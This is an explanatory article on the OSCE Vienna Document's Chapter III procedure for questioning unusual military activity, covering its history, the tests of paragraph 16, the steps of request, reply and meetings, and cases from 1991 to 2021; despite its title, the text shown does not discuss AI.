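# The Vienna Document's 48-hour procedure for questioning unusual military activity, and what it offers for AI-related crises

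## What the Vienna Document is and why it contains a right to ask

A government worried by another state's unusual military activity may send that state a written request for an explanation, and the answer is due within 48 hours. If the government is still worried after the answer, it may request a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all 57 states that have accepted the rule.

The rule is in Chapter III of the Vienna Document, a set of promises about military openness. The states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted the first version in November 1990, and the version in force dates from 2011. Most of the document covers routine matters, such as the data armies exchange each year and the exercises they announce. Chapter III covers military activity that nobody announced.

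### The OSCE and its political promises

The OSCE is a security organisation based in Vienna. Its 57 states include nearly every country in Europe, Russia and the other successors of the Soviet Union, Mongolia, the United States and Canada. It began in the 1970s as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), where the two Cold War blocs and the neutral countries negotiated with each other, and it took its present name in 1995. Dunay (2001) writes in *Coping with Uncertainty* that until 1990 it could be described as a series of conferences. Governments then turned it into a standing organisation, but they kept its institutions weak and small to avoid an unwieldy bureaucracy. Its states are officially called "participating States", a term from the conference years, when there was no organisation to be a member of.

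The promises in the Vienna Document are confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs), which are agreed acts of openness such as announcing an exercise in advance or letting foreign officers watch it. A CSBM requires a state to let others know about its tanks but doesn't limit how many it can keep. According to the U.S. Department of State's introduction to the *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), negotiators designed these measures to make military activity in Europe more open and predictable and so reduce the risk of armed conflict.

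The closing paragraphs of the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) describe all of these measures as "politically binding". Governments have committed to them without making a treaty, so parliaments do not have to ratify them and no state can take another to court for breaking them. The consequences of a breach are political, in that other governments can raise it, publicly if they choose, and trust the offender less the next time.

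A political promise can still have firm wording. Under the 1990 text, the reply to a request "will be transmitted within not more than 48 hours". The next paragraph covers hazardous military incidents, meaning accidents that a neighbour might mistake for something worse, and its wording is softer. The state whose forces are involved "should" provide the information it has in an expeditious manner, with no deadline in hours. Neither paragraph is legally binding, but it is easier to tell when a state has failed to comply with the first.

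Governments could bring the Vienna Document into effect quickly because it was not a treaty. It took effect on 1 January 1991, six weeks after its adoption. Two days after adopting it, the states of NATO and the Warsaw Pact concluded the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which set legally binding limits on heavy weapons. According to the OSCE's *Key documents*, that treaty entered into force on 9 November 1992, after 30 states had ratified it. Although the treaty is legally binding, Russia withdrew in 2023 and many of the other parties have suspended it. Nearly everything the OSCE has produced is politically rather than legally binding. Dunay, writing a decade after the first Vienna Document, counted a single legally binding CSCE or OSCE agreement, a 1992 convention on conciliation and arbitration, which bound only the states that had ratified it.

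### From Helsinki in 1975 to the version of 2011

An army on exercise looks much like an army about to attack when seen from across the border. During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact regularly moved very large forces for manoeuvres. *A new start for the Vienna Document*, a 2010 OSCE article, traces the document's origins to the fear that one side would use such a manoeuvre as cover for a surprise attack.

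The first, modest response to that fear came in 1975, when the 35 states of the CSCE concluded the Helsinki Final Act, a political declaration that contains a *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*. The signatories wanted to strengthen confidence among themselves and reduce the danger that one state would misread another's military activity for lack of clear and timely information. They agreed to give early notice of exercises with 25,000 or more troops, and each state could choose whether to invite foreign observers.

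At Stockholm in 1986, the same states made notice and observation mandatory, extended the area covered to the Urals, introduced yearly calendars of exercises and limits on the largest ones, and accepted inspections on their own territory. These duties are still the core of the Vienna Document's early-warning function.

The Vienna Document of 1990 kept the Stockholm measures and added new ones. States also began to exchange yearly data on their forces, allow on-site checks of that data, arrange visits to air bases, run a communications network between capitals, and meet once a year to discuss how well the measures were working. The document also introduced the chapter on risk reduction, with its right to an explanation. Thirty-four states adopted it, including the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which were both breaking up within a year.

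The later versions follow the upheavals of the 1990s fairly closely. In 1992 the participating States adapted the document to the new countries on former Soviet territory, lowered the thresholds at which a state must invite observers, and wrote more detailed rules on verification. In 1994, after the collapse of Yugoslavia, they widened the criteria for notice and observation and expanded the programme of military contacts. The OSCE's *Potential of the Vienna Document 1999 Mechanisms to Increase Confidence and Stability* also dates the start of information exchange on defence planning to 1994, but the OSCE's 2010 article dates it to 1999. The 1999 version added a chapter encouraging neighbours to agree on extra measures for their own region, in response to the local wars of the decade.

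Then nothing changed for more than ten years. The 2011 version ended that deadlock, but its changes were mostly practical. For example, States may now demonstrate new weapon types to each other before deploying them, and they take account of the host's national and religious holidays when they ask for an inspection. The OSCE's article *Vienna Document 2011* puts most emphasis on a promise to review and reissue the text every five years or sooner. The participating States amended several provisions in the years just after 2011 but have not reissued the text since, so a government that wants to question a neighbour in 2026 still relies on the 2011 edition and those amendments.

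In an ordinary year, the main duties under the Vienna Document are these:

- By 15 December each state sends all the others data on its forces for the coming year, down to the level of brigades and regiments, with the place where each unit is normally based, its strength in troops and its heavy weapons.
- By 15 November it circulates a calendar of the larger exercises it plans for the next year, and it gives detailed notice at least 42 days before each one begins.
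- It invites observers from all other participating States to its largest exercises.
- It accepts a limited number of inspections and evaluation visits by other states that want to check what it has reported.

The first duty also matters for Chapter III. A military activity is "unusual" partly because it takes forces away from their normal peacetime locations, and every government can look up those locations in the December data.

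### Why governments added a rule for the unexpected

Routine notice covers what a state has planned and is willing to announce. The state that carries out an exercise decides for itself whether the exercise is large enough to report. Smaller movements need no notice, and when commanders order troops out without warning them beforehand, notice is due only when the activity starts. A neighbour that sees columns of vehicles on the road and finds nothing in the calendar learns nothing more from these rules. Chapter III lets the neighbour demand an account of the activity without first showing that anyone has broken a rule.

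The timing of the change has to do with how governments saw the end of the Cold War. For decades they had feared a war between two alliances along a known front. By November 1990 that war had become unlikely, and it was much less clear what should worry them now. Dunay describes the participating States as choosing between two expectations, either that there would be no more conflict in Europe or that there would be conflicts whose sources nobody could predict. On the second view, rules against a specific danger made little sense, while a general right to ask would be useful whoever caused the trouble.

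Dunay also thinks governments tacitly assumed that any fighting would not come from the "lasting, premeditated, malign intentions" of a participating State. A government that has alarmed its neighbours by accident, through carelessness or because it is losing control of events at home has good reason to explain itself, and the attention of several dozen other governments may be enough to make it change course. The procedure therefore consists of questions, answers and meetings, with no sanctions at the end. Dunay cites Serbia as a case where the assumption proved wrong.

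He infers the assumption from the softness of the methods and the mood of the period, and offers no negotiator's testimony for it. His account is compatible with the OSCE's 2010 article, which stresses surprise attack, something nobody launches by accident, because the two accounts fit different parts of the document. Notice, observation and limits on large exercises came from Stockholm and the Cold War, and they make a planned attack harder to hide. The request for an explanation came in 1990, and it works best between governments that would both prefer to avoid a war. It is also of some use against a government that would not, because an evasive reply is informative, but nothing in the text suggests that the drafters chiefly had this in mind.

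The other reason was that the CSCE of 1990 had almost no staff and no permanent body that could take up a crisis, so governments wrote procedures that any of them could start. They agreed on four between November 1990 and February 1992. The first was the one for unusual military activities, which diplomats call the Vienna mechanism.

The Vienna Document gives the state that asks more freedom than its closest counterpart, a mechanism for political emergencies that diplomats in Vienna discussed at the same time as the talks on military measures. The United States opposed the emergency mechanism, and it failed to win approval in 1990. Dunay thinks Washington saw no need for a multilateral procedure when it could deal with Moscow directly, and Moscow disliked anything that might let outsiders into its internal affairs. The American position shifted after Soviet forces fired on demonstrators in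 Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, in January 1991. The participating States adopted the emergency procedure in Berlin that June. It has the same 48-hour limit for a reply, but a meeting is much harder to call because twelve other states must support the request. The Soviet delegation had insisted on a total of thirteen so that the European Community, which then had twelve members, could not call a meeting on its own.

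Chapter III has no such requirement. Any single state can ask the question and bring about the meeting, and the questioned state cannot stop it by lobbying potential supporters. Governments probably accepted this because the subject was narrower. They had been reporting troop movements to each other since 1975, whereas a "serious emergency situation" could mean almost anything, including what a state was doing to its own citizens.

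### The people and bodies involved

Most of the procedure runs directly between two governments. They send their messages over the OSCE Communications Network, a computer link between capitals that the states created in 1990. Each state names a contact point that can send and receive messages at any hour. Under the 1990 rules, a message on this network is an official communication from the sending government and may be written in any of the six working languages of the CSCE. The network helps states meet the 48-hour deadline, because a question sent through an embassy could sit in the post over a weekend.

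If a meeting under Chapter III is needed, the OSCE's Chairperson-in-Office convenes and chairs it or sends a representative to do so. The Chairperson-in-Office is the foreign minister of the participating State that chairs the OSCE that year. A meeting of all participating States is a joint session of two bodies in Vienna. The Permanent Council, the regular assembly of the states' ambassadors, deals with political matters. The Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC) handles military matters and is also where states negotiate changes to the Vienna Document. *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)* (Simonet, 2022) follows its history from 1992. Neither body existed in 1990, so the first version of the Vienna Document assigned such meetings to the Conflict Prevention Centre, a small office that the states were then setting up and that is now a department of the OSCE's secretariat.

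The chair is the procedure's weak point at the end of 2026. Switzerland holds it, and the OSCE's *Chairman-in-Office Cassis convenes reinforced Permanent Council to discuss future Chair* (2026) records a special meeting that the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, called on 19 November because the states had not agreed on a successor. Azerbaijan is among the candidates, Liu (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, and some Western governments object to it on human-rights grounds. The foreign ministers met in Lugano in early December but did not reach a decision. "Without a chair, there will be no more Permanent Council," the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel told them, as quoted in *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (Ziegler, 2026). If the talks in Vienna also fail, a government could still send its question on 1 January 2027, and a reply would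 still be due within 48 hours, but it is much less clear who would call the meeting if the reply were unsatisfactory.

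## Deciding whether a military activity can be questioned

A government that wants an explanation must first decide whether the activity falls under paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document. The paragraph's opening sentence contains five tests, and its wording is the same in the 2011 edition as in the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999):

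- The activity is "unusual and unscheduled".
- The forces are outside their "normal peacetime locations".
- The activity is "militarily significant".
- It takes place within the zone of application.
- A participating State "expresses its security concern" about it.

No court or official decides whether an activity meets the tests. The government asking the question decides for itself, and the government receiving it may disagree. Some of the tests leave much more room for disagreement than others.

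### Unusual and unscheduled

"Unscheduled" is the easier word to check, because governments can consult the November calendar of exercises. The American delegation relied on it in April 2021, when Russian forces massed near Ukraine and some had suggested that the troops were preparing for Zapad 2021, a large exercise due that autumn. The OSCE's *81e séance (spéciale) commune du Conseil permanent et du Forum* (2021), the journal of a meeting of all participating states on 14 April, records the American reply that Russia had given the dates of that exercise as 10 to 16 September and had sent no correction.

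Most small exercises never appear in the calendar, and the document doesn't specify whose schedule counts. In *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov* (2021), the head of Russia's arms-control delegation in Vienna defended that spring's activity as "planned" combat training. He also called the relocation of units in April "appropriate to the situation", which sounds more like a reaction to events than a plan. If a plan known only to the general staff made an activity "scheduled", an invasion prepared over a year would be exempt from questioning. "Scheduled" therefore makes sense only if it refers to a schedule that the other states have seen.

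The Vienna Document does not define "unusual". The natural approach is to compare the activity with what the same army normally does at that time of year, in that place and with those units. Russia's foreign ministry made such a comparison in April 2021, when its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the events were no larger than in previous years, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. That answer is relevant if true, but a state that masses troops on a border every spring can call the next build-up usual, even though its neighbour may have more reason to worry each time.

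### Outside normal peacetime locations

Governments have the most evidence for this test, because the December data give the exact position of each land unit's headquarters and the home base of every air combat unit. In April 2021, Ukraine's delegation counted 28 Russian battalions permanently deployed near the border and distinguished them from the forces that Russia was bringing in from their normal locations elsewhere.

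The Vienna Document doesn't specify how far a unit has to be from its headquarters. A brigade on its own firing range a few kilometres away is literally outside its base, but it would hardly pass the other tests. Some forces are also missing from the data. Gavrilov lists the navy, strategic missile forces and logistics units among those the document does not control. Paragraph 16 covers "military forces" without that restriction, but a government worried about unreported units has to find out by other means where they normally are.

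Each state also reports where its own forces are based. If it keeps a brigade in a new place and lists that place in its next December data, the brigade no longer counts as outside its normal peacetime location.

A build-up inside barracks cannot be questioned under this procedure, but a separate rule covers some of these build-ups. A state that plans to add more than 1,000 troops to an active combat unit for more than 21 days must tell the others 42 days ahead. If the state gives the troops no warning, it must report the increase by the time the increase takes effect.

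### Militarily significant

The drafters did not define "militarily significant" either, or give a unit for measuring it. Significance could depend on the size of the force or on what the force could do where it stands. By the second test, three thousand paratroopers would be significant near the capital of a country with a single brigade, but not in central France. Ukraine took this approach in its April 2021 statement, describing the Russian activity as militarily significant "for Ukraine". Most of the dispute over paragraph 16 arises because governments that prefer to count troops look for a figure elsewhere in the document.

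### Inside the zone of application

The zone is the most definite of the five tests. It covers Europe, with the adjoining sea area and air space, and Central Asia. Shakirov (2019) notes in *The Future of the Vienna Document*, a study for the Russian think tank PIR Center, that Russia is included only as far as the Urals. Troops in Siberia are therefore exempt until they move west. The home territory of the United States and Canada is also outside the zone, but the forces they send to Europe are subject to questions.

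Activities at sea or in the air can be questioned only if they also affect security in Europe and form part of activities taking place within Europe. A fleet exercising on its own in the Atlantic is therefore hard to question, even if it is close to another country's coast.

### A state's security concern

Only the asking state can meet the last test, which it does by stating its concern. Any participating State may do this, whether or not it borders the country it is questioning. Its request must give the cause of the concern and, as far as possible, the type and place of the activity, but it does not have to include proof.

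### The thresholds for notice and observers

Other parts of the Vienna Document set numerical thresholds. A state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise that reaches any one of the figures in the first column below, and must invite observers if the exercise reaches any one in the second.

| Forces taking part | Advance notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
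| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious, helicopter or parachute landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

For land exercises, the notification thresholds apply only to forces that are organised as a division or at least two brigades or regiments and are taking part in the same exercise under a single operational command. A general staff that runs three exercises of 8,000 troops in the same week, each under its own commander, can argue that none of them needs notice.

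Exercises that begin without warning to the troops, usually called snap exercises, are exempt from the 42-day notice requirement, and the state need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption lets an army test how quickly its units react, which it could not do if it had announced the test six weeks earlier. But the exemption depends only on whether the troops knew, so it covers exercises of any size, including those their commanders have prepared for months. Gavrilov calls snap exercises "normal elements of combat training" that do not always require notice. Shakirov, who writes with Russia's security interests in view, nevertheless recommends that Moscow be more open about its unannounced readiness checks, because this could address some Western concerns without changing the document.

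States can also stay just under a threshold. Russia and Belarus reported about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in September 2017, enough to require notice but below the 13,000 that would have obliged them to invite observers from every participating State. Western governments thought the true number was much higher, and the German defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of more than 100,000. Much of the gap arose because Russia did not count other drills its forces were holding at about the same time. Belarus still invited observers from several nearby countries, on terms it chose.

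Zapad 2017 would have been hard to question under paragraph 16, which covers unscheduled activities. Russia and Belarus had announced the exercise, so the declared part was scheduled. A neighbour would have had to ask about the drills outside the declared part.

### Why paragraph 16 has no number

The Vienna Document does not explain why it sets no numerical threshold for questioning an activity, but its rules on notice suggest several reasons. A state can plan around a threshold it knows in advance, but it cannot be sure what will alarm its neighbours. A threshold would also require the asking government to know the size of the activity before asking about it. A border guard who sees tanks on a road at night can report that they are there, but not whether there are 240 or 260 across the whole region. Finally, a request under paragraph 16 places little burden on the state that receives it,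 which has to write a reply but does not have to admit foreign officers to its territory, as it would for an inspection.

The drawback is that the two governments can always argue about whether the procedure applies. A state that dislikes a question can declare its activity usual, and nobody can prove it wrong by counting. Governments may also ask questions for political effect. Gavrilov warned that using the Vienna Document to support one state and put pressure on another would discredit the document. He also complained that Western governments had never explained how much information about an exercise is enough, and he wanted the criteria to rest on facts rather than on a "subjective perception of reality".

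His complaint was about whether the information was sufficient, but it applies equally to the trigger. A fixed figure would give him a firmer standard, though Zapad 2017 suggests that states would then argue about how to count.

### Two readings of the text

On the narrow reading, paragraph 16 covers only activities that meet the notification thresholds, and training below those thresholds on a state's own territory is not "unusual". The American delegation attributed the first claim to a Russian diplomatic note in April 2021. Zakharova came close to the second that month when she said that Russian events "on the Russian territory" threaten no one. Russia used this reading in its exchanges with Ukraine, which a later section covers.

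There is a reasonable case for allowing questions only about activities that reach the notice thresholds. The procedure's opening sentence lists several conditions, and if a neighbour's concern were enough, the drafters could have left out the rest. One condition is that the activity be "militarily significant", and the notice thresholds are the obvious figures for defining that term. A defender of this reading could add that governments deliberately kept the freedom to train below those thresholds without reporting it, and that an unlimited right to ask would take away some of that freedom.

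The document's wording mostly counts against the narrow reading, however. The drafters defined "notifiable" in a footnote as their term for activities that need notice, and used it in many places. For example, a state may request an inspection of an area where it believes a notifiable activity is taking place. Paragraph 16 does not use the term. The narrow reading would also make the procedure largely redundant, because states must already report any activity above the thresholds, at the latest when it begins.

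The argument that a state need not answer for activity on its own territory is weaker still. Under paragraph 16.1, the request goes to the state "where the activity is taking place", so the drafters plainly expected governments to answer for what happens there. Zakharova herself said the clauses on unusual activity applied better to the Ukrainian army's operations in Donbas, a region of eastern Ukraine, and so to a state's forces on its own territory. Shakirov records that both Russia and Ukraine received requests under the paragraph in 2014.

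On the broad reading, a state's concern is enough to start the procedure. The strongest support for this reading is that the document gives no ground for refusing to reply. The drafters included grounds for refusing an inspection but put none in paragraph 16. A state may turn down an inspection once it has accepted three in a calendar year, or one from the same country.

The broad reading needs one qualification, because a neighbour's anxiety does not make an activity unusual. Even the British delegation, defending Ukraine's right to ask in April 2021, listed the other tests alongside concern. The broad and narrow readings can be reconciled if the tests govern the content of the exchange. The questioned state must then always reply, but it can use its reply to show that the brigade is on its yearly exercise and cite the calendar entry. If the asking state is still unconvinced, it can raise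 the disagreement in the meetings. This interpretation gives every word in the sentence a purpose without letting the questioned state decide alone whether it has to answer. However, no body has the authority to impose it, so a government that prefers the narrow reading can act on that reading and accept the political consequences.

### Three cases

Suppose a tank brigade with 4,000 troops and 90 tanks leaves its base in January and camps in a forest 500 kilometres away, close to a small neighbour. The brigade is well below every threshold, so its government did not have to announce the move. The neighbour finds the brigade's headquarters in the December data, sees nothing about the move in the calendar and knows that this army normally trains in summer. The neighbour's own army has two brigades. The move meets all five tests if their words have their ordinary meaning. On the narrow reading,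 the other government could reply that 4,000 troops is less than 9,000 and explain nothing further.

In the second case, a state correctly announces an exercise of 11,000 troops ending on 20 September. A request on 15 September would be weak because the activity is on schedule. By 25 September, the troops are still in the field and have set up hospitals. Every notice must include an end date, so the activity has been unscheduled since 21 September by the state's own account. It also exceeds 9,000 troops, and the state cannot rely on the narrow reading in explaining it.

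In the third case, a government fills two regiments with reservists and issues live ammunition, but nobody leaves the barracks. The neighbours have good reason to be alarmed, but the activity fails the location test. They can check whether the state should have reported the extra troops, and they can use a general right in the document to seek clarification of how another state is applying the agreed measures. The reply is due "promptly", with no limit in hours. Once the regiments leave the barracks and head towards the border, the neighbours can send a request under paragraph 16 and expect an answer within 48 hours.

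## Sending the request, answering it and calling the meetings

A government questioning another state's military activity can take up to three steps: a written request, a two-state meeting and an all-state meeting. Each has a 48-hour limit, but the questioning government can wait as long as it likes between them.

### What the request contains and where it goes

Paragraph 16.1 requires a request to state the cause of the concern and very little else. The requesting state describes the type and place of the activity only "to the extent possible", since a government looking across a border may know little more than that vehicles are moving.

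States normally send the request over the network that links their capitals. The Netherlands set up the network in 1992, according to the OSCE's *Communications Network*, and it now has about 150 computers, each with a device that encrypts its traffic with the servers in Vienna. Messages follow numbered standard formats. A request for an explanation uses format F10, so the duty officer in the receiving capital can identify it at once.

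Both the request and the reply must go to all other participating States "without delay". Dunay borrows the word "multi-bilateral" for this arrangement, in which two governments write to each other and the other 55 receive copies. This puts some pressure on the government that has to answer, because even if the small neighbour that sent the request has no satellites, several of the other states do and can compare the reply with their own images.

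The request goes to the state where the activity is taking place, but the troops there may belong to another state, so it is not always obvious whom to ask. On a strict reading, nobody could send Washington a request, because American territory lies outside the zone, but American practice is more generous. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006) obliges American forces to give their host government the facts it needs for its answer. It also sets out how Washington prepares its own reply when another state asks about American troops. When Belarus asked about NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in April 1999, it wrote to seven governments, including the United States, Britain and Italy. A government worried about foreign troops next door would likewise do well to write to both the host and the state whose troops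 they are. If it wrote to only one, it could lose two days before being referred to the other.

### A narrow or a broad question, alone or with others

The wording of the request largely determines how much the other state has to explain. A reply must answer the questions raised and add any other information needed to explain "the activity in question", so if a government asks about one brigade, the reply only has to explain that brigade's activity.

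The general staff on the other side can answer a narrow question in two days, and everyone who reads the exchange can tell whether it has done so. If a state asks which units of a named division are in a named district and when they will leave, a reply about the sovereign right to hold exercises does not answer the question. But the questioned state can answer truthfully about that division and not mention two others arriving by rail. A precise question also reveals to all 57 governments what the asking state has been able to see.

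A broad question, such as one about all forces within 200 kilometres of the border, avoids the first problem, but the reply can be just as broad, and a paragraph about routine training will look like an answer. In 1999 Belarus asked two factual questions, how large the NATO formations were and how long the operation would last. It also asked about the legal basis for the campaign, which invites an argument rather than an explanation.

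A request can combine the two approaches by defining the activity broadly, with an area and dates, and then asking a few specific questions about it. A state can also send several requests. Russia did this on 30 May 2008, when it sent Georgia one request about drone flights over Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, and another about alleged breaches of a 1994 ceasefire agreement. Each needed its own reply, so a good answer to one could not obscure a weak answer to the other.

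A government must also choose whether to act alone. A lone request is the fastest because nobody else has to approve the draft, but acting with others makes it harder for the questioned state to dismiss the matter as a bilateral dispute. Governments acting together usually send separate requests. Austria and Italy each wrote to Yugoslavia on 27 June 1991, when its army was deploying in Slovenia and near the Italian border.

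A state that sends a parallel request also becomes a "requesting State", with its own right to a reply and to call the meetings. An ally that has only voiced support needs an invitation to the two-state meeting, but not to the meeting of all states. The OSCE's *84th Special Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* lists Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia as the first three speakers on an activity raised under paragraph 16.3, followed by the European Union, the United States, Canada and others.

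### The reply

The questioned state has "not more than 48 hours" to answer. The Vienna Document makes no exception for weekends, so a request sent at 5 p.m. on Friday needs an answer by 5 p.m. on Sunday. It does not specify whether the time runs from sending or from receipt, though the difference is small on an electronic network.

Two days is a short time for a large government to prepare a reply. Under the American procedure set out by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the regional military command supplies the facts. The Joint Staff in Washington checks them, compiles them into a package, and circulates it to the command, the armed services and the Pentagon's policy office. The approved package goes to the State Department, which brings in the other agencies concerned and is responsible for the answer. At every stage, officials have to consider whether disclosing a detail would endanger the troops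 or the operation. The reply is therefore edited, and other governments presumably edit theirs too.

Some replies come late. Two weeks after its April 1999 request, Belarus complained that Britain, Italy and what is now North Macedonia had missed the deadline and that Bosnia and Herzegovina had not replied at all. Paragraph 16 sets no penalty for a late reply.

As for the content, the reply must answer the questions and give any other relevant information "to explain the activity in question and dispel the concern". The drafters did not spell this out any further. They did write a detailed list for the notice that states give of large exercises, and it serves well as a model because it contains what military planners in other countries want to know. A reply modelled on it would cover:

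- the name and general purpose of the activity, the states taking part and the level of command in charge;
- the number of troops, the units down to brigade or regiment, and the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, helicopters and planned aircraft sorties;
- the area, with coordinates, and the dates and tactical purpose of each phase, from deployment to the return of the troops;
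- any change from what the state announced in its yearly calendar, and any connection with other activities at the same time.

Since the activity is by definition unscheduled, a full reply would also explain why the state had not announced it and say when the units will return to their normal locations. The return date is probably the most useful part of any reply, because other governments can check whether a brigade has gone home by the 20th but cannot check a statement of peaceful purpose.

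Paragraph 18 also encourages a questioned state to invite other states to visit. The host decides on the arrangements, pays the costs inside its country and must invite the states that it understands to be worried. It must also tell all the other states the reason for the visit, the area to be visited and who is invited. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that governments expected the guests to be defence attachés already posted to embassies in the host country, so a visit need not take long to organise. Paragraph 18 applies "without prejudice" to any action under paragraph 16, so a state that has offered a visit must still attend a meeting called before the visit takes place.

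The asking state alone decides whether the reply is good enough, and it can move to the next step even if most other states would find the reply complete. A conscientious reply may still help the state that gives it, because other states that read it will be less inclined to support a government that keeps asking after a proper answer.

### The two-state meeting

Under paragraph 16.2, only the requesting state may ask for a meeting with the responding state, "after considering the reply provided". It must tell all the other participating States about its request without delay, and the meeting must follow within 48 hours.

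The rules prevent some obvious ways of stalling. If the two governments don't agree on a venue, they meet at the Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna. The Chairperson-in-Office or a representative presides, which leaves little room to argue about the chair. However, paragraph 16 does not cover a case in which the chairing state is one of the two parties. The separate emergency procedure of 1991 does, by passing the chair to a country that is not involved.

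Other states may attend if one of the two invites them. The drafters had particularly in mind states that have voiced concern or may be taking part in the activity. According to the OSCE's (2008) *Summary of OSCE Mechanisms and Procedures*, each side can invite states on its own. The asking state can bring its allies, and the other can bring the government whose troops are exercising with its own. A meeting of two states can grow to ten, so it is worth settling beforehand who is coming.

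Afterwards the chair consults as appropriate, writes a report and sends it to all participating States without delay. Neither side has to approve it. The two sides may also write a joint report, as Hungary and Yugoslavia did in August 1991.

The Hungarian case best shows why a government might want the smaller meeting. Yugoslav aircraft had repeatedly crossed into Hungarian airspace during the war in Croatia, and some people in Budapest wanted a meeting of all the states to draw public attention, but the government chose the smaller one. According to Dunay, the main aim was to keep the larger meeting in reserve in case the flights continued. A ceasefire deadline set by the European Community had not yet run out, and calling all the states together would have signalled that Hungary expected Yugoslavia to break it. The CSCE's bodies were also in recess, so delegates would have had to hurry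 back to Vienna.

A smaller meeting also makes it easier to admit a mistake. A general who would not admit to 57 delegations that a pilot got lost may admit it to a neighbour and a chairperson, even knowing that a report will follow. This helps only if there has been a mistake. If the other side is planning an attack, the meeting gives them up to two more days to prepare.

### The all-state meeting

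Under paragraph 16.3 either state, or both together, may ask for a meeting of all participating States, and the Chairperson-in-Office must convene it within 48 hours. The two states present their views and commit to work "in good faith" towards a solution that both can accept. The Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation then assess the situation together and may recommend measures to stabilise it and halt the activities that caused the concern.

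The questioned state can also call the all-state meeting. Dunay writes that the procedure remains "under the full and exclusive control" of the state that started it, but this is true only of the request and the two-state meeting. A case from after he wrote shows the difference. On 28 May 2008 Georgia questioned Russia about the loss of a Georgian drone over Abkhazia. After the two met and the chair reported, Russia was the first to ask for the all-state meeting, and Georgia made the same request a day later. A questioned government that thinks it has a good case, or has countercharges to make, may prefer to choose the timing itself. A state that sends a request should therefore be ready to defend it before all the other states, even if it planned to keep the matter small.

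A recommendation needs consensus, which in the OSCE means that any state can block it by objecting. This includes the questioned state, which is a member of both bodies. In a talk printed in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Promoting Military Stability and Security* (2017), Benno Laggner, the Swiss diplomat who coordinated the work on the Vienna Document, listed the consensus rule among the things that had hindered Chapter III. In April 2008 the chair of the OSCE proposed that the Permanent Council only ask the Forum for expert advice on the drone incident, but the proposal failed for lack of consensus. Georgia and the chair of the Permanent Council then put the question to the Forum themselves.

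Any recommendation the meeting passes is only advice to the states concerned. If it passes none, paragraph 16 provides no higher body to turn to and no date for a second meeting. The 1991 meeting that Austria requested ended with a statement by the chairman, and the 2008 meetings ended with reports circulated afterwards. Delegations can ask for their statements to be attached to the journal of the meeting, which preserves what they said. The states can also return to ordinary means, such as an inspection or a debate in the next regular session, and the asking state can make a new request if the activity continues.

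Participants at the Austrian workshop where Laggner spoke discussed ways around the consensus rule, such as sending a fact-finding mission with the agreement of all states but one, or on the authority of the Chairperson-in-Office or the Secretary General alone. But states also need consensus to amend the Vienna Document. At the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2011), which adopted the current edition, Germany, Britain, Austria and Ireland all mentioned proposals on risk reduction that were still waiting for agreement. "Just saying 'no' should not be an option," the British delegation said. States kept that option, and a state that expects to face questions has little reason to give it up.

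### Going straight to the all-state meeting

Dunay finds the text unclear on whether a government must hold the two-state meeting before it can call a meeting of all participating states. Only the order of the paragraphs suggests that it must, he argues, and in practice the requesting state has chosen whichever meeting it wanted.

The wording supports his view. Under paragraph 16.2, the requesting state considers the reply and may "then" ask for a two-state meeting, so that meeting follows the request and reply. Paragraph 16.3 has no such link and does not mention the two-state meeting, but it refers to a requesting and a responding state, which presupposes that someone has sent a request. A government can therefore skip the two-state meeting, but it would be hard to justify skipping the request.

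Dunay's reading has less support in practice than he suggests. He writes that all but two of the cases in the 1990s went to the full membership. In the OSCE's list of every use up to June 2008, four cases reached an all-state meeting. In the 1991 case, the state went there directly from the reply. In the three from 2008, Georgia and Russia held the two-state meeting first and waited for the chair's report. The 1991 case shows that a state can skip the two-state meeting, and nobody seems to have refused an all-state meeting on this ground, but this does not amount to a settled custom.

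Dunay also sees a drawback. A government that goes to the full membership at once has used the strongest measure the procedure offers, leaving it no further step on the "escalation ladder" if the troops stay or more arrive. It could formally call more meetings of all the states, but Dunay thinks this would be politically awkward. He is probably right, because ambassadors tire of hearing both sides repeat themselves.

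The smaller meeting is worth the two days it takes when the activity may be an accident or a ceasefire is just taking hold. In June 1991, however, fighting had begun across Austria's border, and a private talk with Belgrade was unlikely to stop it. The situation could hardly wait, so it made little sense for Austria to keep a measure in reserve. A government in that position gains both time and witnesses by skipping the smaller meeting.

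### The 144-hour clock

If the asking state reacts instantly and everyone else uses the full time allowed, the three limits add up to 144 hours, or six days. The table shows this timeline for a request sent at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

| Step | Who must act | Hours allowed | Latest moment | Hours since the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the request | Questioned state | 48 | Wednesday, 9:00 | 48 |
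| Two-state meeting | Both states and the chair | 48 | Friday, 9:00 | 96 |
| All-state meeting | Chairperson-in-Office | 48 | Sunday, 9:00 | 144 |

Without the two-state meeting, the all-state meeting is due on Friday at nine, after 96 hours. The process can run faster, because 48 hours is the upper limit for each step. In 1991 the meeting Austria requested took place the day after the request. In 2008 the joint meetings took place within one or two days of being requested.

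More often the process will run slower, because the table leaves out the stages that have no deadline. The longest usually comes before Monday morning, when a government has to notice the activity, decide whether it is worth a diplomatic incident, and perhaps consult its allies, with no time limit for sending a request. After the reply, the asking state may take an hour or a month to consider it. Belarus received its last answer in April 1999 and waited six days before raising the matter in a joint session, where it spoke under "any other business".

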